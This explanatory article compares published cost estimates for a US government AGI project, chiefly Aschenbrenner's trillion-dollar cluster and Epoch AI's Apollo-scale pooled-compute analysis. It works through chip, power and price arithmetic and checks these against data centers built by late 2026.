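# What a government-run AGI project would cost: published estimates and their assumptions

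## What a cost estimate for a state AGI project includes

A state AGI project is a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Advocates usually name it after the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb for the United States, or CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run jointly near Geneva. No government has published a full price for one. The available estimates come from think tanks, researchers and commentators, and range from about €30 billion to more than $1 trillion. They differ partly because people disagree over how hard AGI will be to build, but much of the spread comes from pricing different things. One estimate may cover a single installation of chips, while another covers several years of a whole institution's costs.

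### What the money buys

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model does its tasks well. Researchers measure that computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total for a model is its training compute. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that of xAI's later Grok 3 at about 4 × 10^26. Grok 3's figure is about twenty times as large, or a little more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

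The usual unit for comparing chips is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) at 16-bit precision. A newer chip with twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents. A single H100 at full speed would need more than 650 years to repeat GPT-4's training, so developers connect many thousands of chips into a cluster, which adds the cost of switches and cables. Real clusters also run well below their rated speed, because chips wait for data from one another and sometimes fail. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. At 40%, a common assumption, an H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

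The capital cost of a state AGI project is what it spends up front on chips, networking, buildings, cooling and power equipment such as transformers. Its operating cost is what it spends on an ongoing basis for electricity, salaries, repairs and rented services. The frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models, already pay for all of this, and a state project would compete with them for the same chips and people.

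A state AGI project continues to incur costs after training ends. Running the finished model is called inference, whether it answers one question or ten thousand copies of it work on a research problem for a month. A government that wants to use its AGI will need chips for inference for as long as the project lasts. It will also want to protect the model's weights from theft, which requires guards, vetted staff, hardened buildings and isolated networks. Security is hard to price separately because much of its cost is included in higher prices for the other items.

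Algorithmic progress reduces the compute developers need to reach a given capability. If a new training method cuts the requirement to a third, a training run of 9 × 10^27 FLOP becomes one of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the same cluster finishes it in 30 days instead of 90.

### From compute to dollars

Two lines of arithmetic connect a training run to its capital cost:

chips needed = training compute ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training)

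capital cost = chips needed × all-in price per chip

An "all-in" chip price includes the chip's share of the networking, the building and the power equipment. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would use about 25 times as much compute as Grok 3's training did. In 100 days, one H100-equivalent at 40% utilization contributes 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so finishing the run in that time would take about 2.9 million chips. At an all-in price of $30,000 each, they would cost about $87 billion.

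The result of the first line is directly or inversely proportional to every term in it, so a mundane assumption can matter as much as a technical one. Extending the run from 100 to 200 days halves the number of chips needed, while a drop in utilization from 40% to 20% doubles it.

The illustrative total covers 3 million chips, a rounded-up figure, plus electricity and staff for four years. It is a reference budget for comparing assumptions, not a forecast of what AGI will cost.

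| Item | Assumption | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | 3 million H100-equivalents at $20,000 each | $60 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $10,000 per H100-equivalent | $30 billion |
| Electricity | 2.25 gigawatts (GW), day and night, at $0.07 per kilowatt-hour | about $5.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at $1 million a year | $12 billion |
| Total | | about $107 billion |

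The cluster can perform 3 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million FLOP in 100 days, which comes to slightly more than 10^28.

Capital costs make up 84% of the total. Cutting the price of chips and networking by 10% would save $6 billion, more than the four-year electricity bill. Doubling the staff would add $12 billion, about a ninth of the total.

The prices in the table are round assumptions, and the chip price is on the low side. At $20,000 per H100-equivalent, a dollar of hardware buys 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Berg and Ho started from 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar for the H100 in 2025, which implies about $45,000 of hardware per chip, and they assumed that this ratio improves by 30% a year. After two years, an H100-equivalent would cost about $27,000, which would raise the first item in the table from $60 billion to $81 billion.

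The power figure is also based on chips newer than the H100. It is 2.25 GW for 3 million H100-equivalents, or 750 watts each. Berg and Ho estimate that a server with eight H100s uses 10,200 watts, or about 1,400 watts per chip after they add 10% for cooling and other overheads. They also assumed that hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would lower the figure to roughly 715 watts after two years. A project that bought actual H100s would need about 4.2 GW and pay about $10 billion for electricity.

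The table has no row for security or for inference, which has to share the chips with training. A 100-day training run takes up about 7% of four years, leaving the cluster free the rest of the time for experiments, failed attempts and running the finished model. Amortized cost spreads the capital cost over the equipment's useful life and charges each run only for the share of that life it uses. If everything lasts four years, the 10^28 FLOP run has an amortized capital cost of about $6 billion, although the project needs $90 billion before the run can start.

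### Three ways of fixing the size

The formula gives the price of a given amount of compute. The amount has to be chosen separately, and the method for choosing it varies between estimates.

One method is to extend the trend in training compute. An earlier Epoch AI study, which Berg and Ho cite, examined whether this compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Starting from Grok 3's 4 × 10^26 FLOP, growth at that pace would pass 10^28 FLOP in a little over two years. An estimator can take the trend's value for the year the project is due to finish and price the cluster needed for a training run of that size. This gives the cost of keeping up with the trend, but the trend doesn't show whether a model trained with that much compute would be an AGI.

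An estimate can also start with a sum of money. Berg and Ho noted that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) at its peak and that NASA took about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo program. Those shares came to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year when they wrote in 2025. At the reference budget's all-in price, one year at the Apollo share would buy roughly 8 million H100-equivalents. The reference budget, at about $27 billion a year, is less than 0.1% of GDP. Historical shares are a reasonable guide to what a country has been willing to pay for something it badly wanted, but they don't show how much compute AGI needs. They are also peak figures, so applying one to several consecutive years assumes a larger effort than the original.

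The third way is to match a private rival, on the reasoning that a state project with less compute than the leading company would not be worth having. If that company plans a fleet of 5 million H100-equivalents, the state needs at least as many, and the capital cost at $30,000 each is $150 billion. If the company doubles its fleet while the state is still building, matching it would cost $300 billion. IFP, a think tank that studies US science policy, doubts that the federal government should compete at all. It judged industry's spending on compute to be so far beyond what the federal government can afford that the Department of Energy might do better as a coordinator than as a leader.

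In practice the methods overlap. Berg and Ho checked their Apollo figure against a projection of Nvidia's revenue and found that US spending on AI hardware was already on track to average about $230 billion a year. A project on the Apollo scale would therefore roughly equal what American companies were going to spend anyway. The cost then depends heavily on whether the government buys new chips or pools the ones that companies own. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times the compute it would otherwise have. A pooled project might add little to national spending on chips, but the government would still have to pay the owners, and that amount can't be calculated from a hardware cost formula.

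### What official bodies have priced

The best-known official call for such a project is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published in November 2024. The commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, defined as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. It asks Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the funding to pay for them. It also recommends that the Secretary of Defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, a priority status for defense orders. This would shorten the project's wait for chips more than it would lower their price.

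The recommendation contains no dollar figure, and the commissioners did not settle what the government would own. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had more or less left the design to the executive branch. The design affects how the project's costs are recorded as well as how it is managed. A government that rents a company's cluster pays a yearly fee, recorded as an operating cost, instead of the tens of billions up front that owning one would require.

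Two months later, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made a more ambitious proposal. It called for several AGI "moonshots" in parallel, including a cluster on a military base near Washington. It argued that AGI is not purely a hardware contest, so the country could afford more than one attempt. The memo gives no price, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the reference budget, where hardware and the buildings around it are 84% of the cost. Three attempts of that size would cost nearly three times as much unless they took turns on one cluster.

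The federal government has committed money to the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to scientific research, rather than to a project to build AGI. President Trump launched the program by executive order in November 2025 without a defined budget, as Scientific American reported. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out commitments to problems such as childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of new materials. The announcement does not mention AGI. More than 15 agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as awards. The White House did not break the $5 billion down by agency or year, but it clearly covers more than one year. Skinner, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, reported that the Department of War alone expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026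 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

Not all of the $5 billion is new money, either. Before the July announcement, IFP counted $320 million in awards for the mission's shared computing and data platform and another $294 million on offer to research teams, most of it from existing Department of Energy budgets. Even if the whole $5 billion went to a cluster at $30,000 per H100-equivalent, it would buy about 167,000 of them, enough for a 100-day run of roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is somewhat larger than Grok 3's training run and about a seventeenth of the run that the reference budget pays for.

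The Department of Energy's own request is smaller and less certain. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* asks for $1.2 billion for a new office that would oversee the Genesis Mission and support AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. The office received nothing in fiscal 2026. The supercomputers are for scientists to run simulations and train specialized models, and the office's stated aims don't include training a general model to rival the frontier labs'. According to the House Science Committee, the administration moved the $1.2 billion out of the department's Office of Science, and the House spending bill left the new office unfunded. The Senate was still deliberating when IFP wrote. The $1.2 billion may overlap with the $5 billion, so adding them could count some money twice.

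On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a group of officials who will coordinate federal AI policy and consult companies, consumers and religious organizations. The task force has no stated mandate to build a model. The article mentions no budget, and none appears to have followed by early December.

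One federal total does come close to the reference budget, but agencies had not committed most of it. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found that 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with AI in their descriptions had a potential value of $91.8 billion, nearly 99% of it at the Defense Department. Potential value is the most that agencies could pay if they used every contract in full. They had committed $7.2 billion, spread across many separate purchases by 28 agencies.

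## Leopold Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster (2024)

Official bodies have not given a price, but Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster he expects a US government AGI project to build would cost more than $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on where he thought AI was heading. He now runs a hedge fund focused on AI, which gives him a financial interest in the boom he forecast.

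The figure comes from the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Aschenbrenner started with the cluster that trained GPT-4, assumed that the largest training cluster would keep growing at the recent rate, and estimated its size and cost in 2030. He described the results as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

### From GPT-4 to 100 million chips

Aschenbrenner gave most of the costs only as ranges. The fourth column of the table adds the point figures that his assumptions imply.

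| Year | H100-equivalents | Aschenbrenner's cost | Implied cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | $500 million | 10 megawatts (MW) |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | $5 billion | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | $27 billion | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | $150 billion | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | $830 billion | 100 GW |

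Aschenbrenner starts from an outside estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100. An H100 is two to three times as fast, so 25,000 A100s are equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. That is consistent with GPT-4's training compute of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization would perform in about two months.

From there the cluster grows about 3.2-fold, or half an order of magnitude, each year. Eight years of growth at that pace, counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, multiplies the cluster by 10,000, to 100 million H100-equivalents. In 100 days at 40% utilization, a cluster that size could perform about 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 35 times as much as the reference budget's training run.

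Aschenbrenner reached the $500 million figure for GPT-4's cluster in two ways. The first uses an hourly price for the chips. At $1 per A100-hour, 25,000 A100s cost $219 million a year, or about $440 million to $660 million over two to three years. The second uses the purchase price of the hardware. At about $25,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $250 million, and Aschenbrenner assumed that chips make up half the cost of a cluster, which brings the total to $500 million. The other half covers power, the building, cooling, networking and maintenance staff.

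That half is a little high. An analysis he cited puts the chips at about 40% of the total, and he got to 50% by leaving out the cost of capital, meaning interest and the return investors expect. If it were included, the same $250 million of chips would imply a $625 million cluster, and every later cost in the table would rise by a quarter. A government also pays interest on what it borrows, though usually at a lower rate than a company.

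Aschenbrenner considered it a mistake to use the much lower figure often quoted for GPT-4, about $100 million, which covers only the rent on the chips for the months of training. A developer can't rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, because no owner keeps one that size idle. The developer also needs the chips before and after the main run, for small experiments that reduce the risk of failure, for failed runs and for other models. Aschenbrenner's hourly method also uses a rental price, but over most of a chip's working life, so the result is close to the cost of building the cluster.

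This is the right way to count the cost of a state project, because the rental figure is close to an amortized cost and leaves out most of the money needed up front.

### How much depends on the price of chips

If computing power cost the same in 2030 as when Aschenbrenner wrote, a cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost 10,000 × $500 million, or $5 trillion. He reduced this to about $1 trillion by assuming that price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) improves by around 35% a year. He did not say for how many years, but six is the natural reading because his $25,000 price for an H100 is from 2024. Six years of 35% improvement would make computing about 6.1 times cheaper, reducing the $5 trillion to $0.83 trillion.

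| Annual gain in price-performance | Improvement over six years | Cost of the 2030 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0-fold | $1.7 trillion |
| 26% | 4.0-fold | $1.3 trillion |
| 30% | 4.8-fold | $1.0 trillion |
| 35% | 6.1-fold | $0.8 trillion |
| 50% | 11.4-fold | $0.4 trillion |

Counting all eight years from 2022 would lower the result for a 35% annual gain to about $450 billion. The starting year therefore changes the result nearly as much as raising the annual gain from 35% to 50%.

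Aschenbrenner's own evidence suggests a rate below 35%. He noted that the best AI chips had improved less than tenfold in FLOP/s per dollar over the previous decade, or under 26% a year, and he expected progress to slow, if anything. He appears to have chosen 35% because it gives a round figure of roughly $1 trillion. His rate is still close to other estimates. Berg and Ho assumed 30%, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about the same figure for the historical trend. At 30%, the 2030 cluster costs almost exactly $1 trillion.

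The growth rate of the cluster itself is a shakier assumption. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 large AI clusters, found that the computing power of the leading ones doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Starting from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, that pace gives 24 million in 2030 instead of 100 million, which cuts the bill by a factor of four. Raising the assumed annual improvement in price-performance from 20% to 50% has about the same effect. Epoch AI, summarizing the study, put the largest system of 2030 at hundreds of billions of dollars and 9 GW of power.

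Aschenbrenner allowed for an error in the other direction, saying $1 trillion might buy about three times as much compute as his table shows. Even without that extra compute, his figure implies a steep fall in prices, to an all-in cost of about $8,300 per H100-equivalent in 2030, compared with $30,000 in the reference budget. At the reference budget's price, 100 million H100-equivalents would cost $3 trillion.

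### One cluster, the world's spending and the cost of AGI

The $1 trillion is the capital cost of a single cluster. In a separate table, Aschenbrenner projected annual worldwide AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. That total roughly doubles every year. It grows more slowly than the cost of the largest cluster because he expected a few leading labs to take a rising share of the world's chips. It is still much larger than the cost of one cluster because several companies would be building at once and most chips would be running finished models for customers.

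Aschenbrenner's estimate for AGI itself is far lower than either figure. Situational Awareness says it is "pretty likely we'll only need a ~$100B cluster, or less, for AGI". The trillion-dollar cluster might be for training and running superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), or for AGI if that proved harder than he expected. He also thought that having the most compute would still matter after someone had built AGI.

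Aschenbrenner forecasts that total AI investment will reach a trillion dollars a year by 2027, and that a single cluster in 2030 will use a fifth or more of US electricity. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* combines the two figures, presenting both as what he expects AGI's computing power to need.

Aschenbrenner is the person most associated with a trillion-dollar AGI project, but his price for AGI is $100 billion, close to the $90 billion of capital in the reference budget. At the $15,000 per H100-equivalent that his assumptions imply for 2028, $100 billion buys 6.6 million H100-equivalents, about twice the reference budget's 3 million. The $100 billion matches his timeline, in which models trained on a cluster costing at least that much start to automate software engineering and other office work in 2027 or 2028. He didn't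 derive it from an estimate of how much compute AGI needs.

### The government project and who pays for it

A later chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, although he also argued that private companies could not protect AGI from foreign spies or be trusted to command it. He expected something short of outright nationalization, perhaps a joint venture between the AI labs, the cloud companies and the government that resembled the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the trillion-dollar cluster would be built in record time.

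The closest the chapter comes to a budget is its prediction that Congress "will appropriate trillions for chips and power". Aschenbrenner did not say how much of that sum would be public or private money, or over how many years it would be spent. He also wanted constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for the data centers, but did not estimate the cost of either.

Aschenbrenner's figure of "trillions" is also higher than the cost of the cluster, and he didn't explain the difference. Spending on the supply chain may explain it. He estimated that making hundreds of millions of AI chips a year would take dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, and that with memory, packaging and networking the investment could pass $1 trillion. If a government paid for the factories and then bought the chips at market prices, it would pay for part of the factories twice, because the price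 of a chip includes a share of the factory's cost.

It is also unclear whether the public would pay for the cluster. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to finance most of the investment leading up to it. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and he argued that revenue from a system that could do even a fraction of their work would pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. He gave national security as a fallback reason for building it. As with Berg and Ho's pooled project, the federal share would depend on how much of the cluster companies already owned and what the government paid them for it. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar figure is best read as the value of the equipment the project would control.

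The political half of the forecast has not come true so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a point-by-point review of the essay, found that by late May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions. The closest thing to his project was Stargate, a private plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to put $500 billion into data centers over four years. His deadline is 2028, so the forecast could still come true.

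### What companies had built by late 2026

His hardware predictions have been much more accurate. He predicted that the largest cluster in 2024 would have 100,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI's Colossus 1, in Memphis, reached that number in September, according to Epoch AI's list of record-holding data centers. The site has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts it at 276,000 H100-equivalents and $12.9 billion, an average of about $47,000 each. At that average, the original 100,000 would have cost a little under $5 billion, in line with his "billions". But he published in June 2024, when companies had already ordered many of these chips, so his 2024 figures were not much of a forecast.

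The 2026 row is a better test. The table below compares it with three of the largest sites, using estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *AI data centers updates*. The power figures for the real sites leave out cooling.

| | H100-equivalents | Power | Capital cost | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 2026 row | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | $27 billion (implied) | $27,000 |
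| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI), August | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | $32,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI), November | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | $31,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic), October | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | $48,000 |

By late November, Colossus 2 had grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI. At the August price per unit, that is about $47 billion of equipment. Aschenbrenner was right about the size, power and cost, to the precision he claimed. He was also close on the growth rate. He projected 3.2-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. That estimate uses ten data points, and when Epoch AI simulated the errors in them, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

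However, his table is about training clusters, and a data center is not necessarily one cluster. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and owners can split a site between training and inference. The largest group of chips used for a single training run in 2026 may well have been smaller than a million H100-equivalents. If so, his forecast of training cluster size was somewhat high.

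Prices have also fallen more slowly than he assumed. His GPT-4 cluster works out at $50,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024 prices, compared with $31,000 or $32,000 for Abilene and Colossus 2. That means compute per dollar improved by 25% to 28% a year. The true improvement is probably smaller, because his $50,000 includes some running costs, such as maintenance staff, and Epoch AI's figures do not. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips, shows hardly any improvement on this measure. If compute per dollar kept improving by 25% a year until 2030, the trillion-dollar cluster would cost $1.3 trillion.

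The 2028 row already looks too high. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest site it projects for the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with Aschenbrenner's 10 million for that year. The largest planned site by power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW in mid-2028, less than a quarter of his 10 GW. Companies could close part of the gap by linking several campuses into one cluster, but so far they have done this only at smaller scales.

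The shortfall is smaller in dollars. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, Fairwater Wisconsin would cost $100 billion. That matches the price Aschenbrenner put on AGI, in about the year he expected it, although the money would buy less computing than his table implies.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of total investment was too low. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had spent more than $515 billion on capital projects by the end of September 2026 and planned $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the total at as much as $828 billion when SpaceX, which now includes xAI, is added. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's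 warehouses, but leave out all smaller buyers. In May, Epoch AI expected the world's AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, about twice Aschenbrenner's $500 billion and a year earlier than he projected. Converge Digest (2026) reported that the market research firm Dell'Oro expects spending on all data centers to pass $1 trillion in 2026, so the AI share may be somewhat below that.

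His figure for 2024 is harder to check. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four companies' capital spending in 2026 is nearly three times their 2024 level, which implies about $250 billion for 2024. His $150 billion for AI alone is plausible if AI accounted for a bit more than half of that.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for the number of chips was more accurate. His table gives "10s of millions" for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that total sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the world's stock tripled that year, so buyers added about 13 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in the computing power of new chips at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, buyers would add roughly 33 million in 2026.

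It is unclear whether anyone could put $1 trillion into a single cluster in 2030. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count already spent more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. TelecomTV's *AI buildout maintains momentum* gives Dell'Oro's longer-range forecast that worldwide data center spending will pass $3 trillion by 2030, well short of Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion for AI alone. A trillion-dollar cluster would take about a third of a year's spending at that level. By comparison, all the equipment in Colossus 2 is worth about 5% of worldwide AI investment in 2026.

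## Epoch AI's estimate of a US project at Apollo-level spending (2025)

Aschenbrenner extended a growth trend to 2030 and estimated what that year's cluster would cost. A year later, in July 2025, Berg and Ho instead calculated how much compute the United States could buy if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. They concluded that such a project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, 500 times Grok 3's training compute and 20 times the run in the reference budget.

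Epoch AI describes a project in which the US government takes the initiative and pools private companies' chips and other AI resources. It assumes the project has enough money and political support, so that it can focus on physical limits. It doesn't claim that a model trained with 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be an AGI.

### From a share of GDP to a training run

In a footnote, Berg and Ho used the Apollo-era figure of $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP, to calculate the size of a training run, as follows.

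| Step | Assumption | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $244 billion a year for three years | $732 billion |
| Hardware share | 80% of spending | $586 billion |
| Price-performance | 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, improving 30% a year | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP at full speed |
| Utilization | 40% | 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 8-bit arithmetic | twice the speed of 16-bit | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

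The third row amounts to about 17 million H100-equivalents. Because prices fall, annual hardware spending of $195 billion buys 4.3 million in the first year, 5.6 million in the second and 7.3 million in the third. At the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP, total spending, hardware and compute all halve, to $366 billion, 8.6 million H100-equivalents and 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP.

The last row doubles the result because chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones. This assumption is fair because major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. But the reference budget uses 16-bit speeds, and the same doubling would bring its run to 2 × 10^28 FLOP. When both estimates use the same number format, Berg and Ho's project costs about seven times as much as the reference budget and trains a model with about six times the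 compute.

Berg and Ho quoted only the cost per year, which adds up to $732 billion over the three years. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, put the full cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion and of Apollo at $98 billion, in 2008 dollars. Together they cost roughly $175 billion in 2025 prices, less than a quarter of the $732 billion. Most of the difference comes from the growth of the economy since those programs.

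The assumption about falling chip prices has little effect on the result. Epoch AI now estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips people buy has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Replacing 30% with 49% increases the training run only from 1.2 × 10^29 to 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, because the project spends a third of its money in the first year, before prices have fallen.

The share of money spent on hardware matters more. Chips and networking take 56% of the reference budget, and buildings, power and staff take the rest. At that share, Berg and Ho's run shrinks to 8.3 × 10^28 FLOP. A lower starting price would make the run larger. Theirs implies about $45,000 of hardware per H100-equivalent in the first year, while Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene cost $31,000 to $32,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, including buildings. At $32,000, $732 billion would buy about 23 million H100-equivalents,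 before paying for electricity and staff.

### Pooling the country's chips

Berg and Ho's second method starts from Nvidia's data center revenue rather than a government budget. They multiplied that revenue by the US share of the world's AI compute and depreciated the chips over four years, which gave $99 billion of AI hardware in the United States in 2025. Extending the trend, they expected about $230 billion more each year. They calculated that a project controlling all of this hardware would have 27 million H100-equivalents and could complete a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

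The last figure, 3 × 10^29 FLOP, is too high for the inputs. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, 27 million H100-equivalents perform 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days (27 million × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds). Reaching 3 × 10^29 would require 64% utilization or a run of about 160 days, and Berg and Ho mention neither. The lower figure is the better one to use because it agrees with their headline estimate of 2 × 10^29.

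The two routes also imply different prices per H100-equivalent. The first gives 17 million for $732 billion, or $43,000 each, and the second gives 27 million for about $789 billion, or $29,000 each. Rising spending explains part of the gap, because it puts more of the purchases in later years, when chips are cheaper. Berg and Ho did not show how they converted dollars into chips.

Epoch AI also wrote that its run would be about ten times as large as Aschenbrenner's work implied for 2028. His cluster for that year has 10 million H100-equivalents, which would perform about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit speed. Epoch's run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP is nearly nine times as large. A factor of 2.7 comes from having more chips, a factor of 2 comes from 8-bit arithmetic, and the remaining factor of 1.6 is the excess in Epoch's calculation.

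Berg and Ho said the project would put AI about two years ahead of schedule. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 3, released in February 2025, private developers would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about August 2029. A project that reached that level by the end of 2027 would be about 20 months ahead of them. With the 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP from the first route, it would be about 15 months ahead. Berg and Ho estimated that putting existing compute under one organization would alone bring about a year of progress.

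### Whether pooled chips count as a cost

Berg and Ho wrote that the project would cost less each year, as a share of GDP, than NASA did during the Apollo program. They left open how much the project would rely on the private sector, and so did not say who would pay. The table gives rough prices for three ways of getting 27 million H100-equivalents.

| Arrangement | Federal cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
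| Purchase | about $810 billion | $30,000 each, as in the reference budget |
| Rental for 100 days | about $110 billion | OpenAI's average rate in 2025 |
| Seizure without payment | close to zero | owners and their lenders take the loss |

The rental rate is a rough inference. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during the year. Dividing the spending by the midpoint of those capacity figures gives about $15,000 per H100-equivalent per year. Rental prices have since risen by about 30%, which would raise the cost of the 100 days to nearly $145 billion, before adding experiments and failed runs.

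Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for nationalizing the AI companies and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, so confiscation on those terms would probably end up in court. It would also shift the cost of the equipment from taxpayers to shareholders and lenders without reducing it.

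Pooling chips would also take them away from other work. Taking over the best-known labs' compute would not be enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of that was rented. Epoch AI found from records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute. These companies use it for advertising and recommendation systems as well as AI models, and rent much of it to other businesses.

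A national training run would take chips away from those users for more than three months. Spare capacity is also scarce. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for AI-generated text seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Pooled compute should therefore count as a cost of the project even if the government doesn't pay for it. Leaving it out gives the federal appropriation, which is useful to Congress but a poor measure of what the project would use up. Rent is the closest measure of that cost for a single 100-day run, while the purchase price is closer if the project keeps the chips for years.

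### Chip supply, prices and time

The second route assumes that the United States keeps its share of the world's AI chips, and so far it has. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI data summarized by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Reporting in Taiwan on the same data, 何 (2026) put the US share at 78% for the first half of 2026 in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

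Berg and Ho pointed out that a national project might start during a war, for example over Taiwan, and that Nvidia would then be less likely to deliver all the chips. Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. A war might therefore make the government willing to spend more while reducing the supply of chips.

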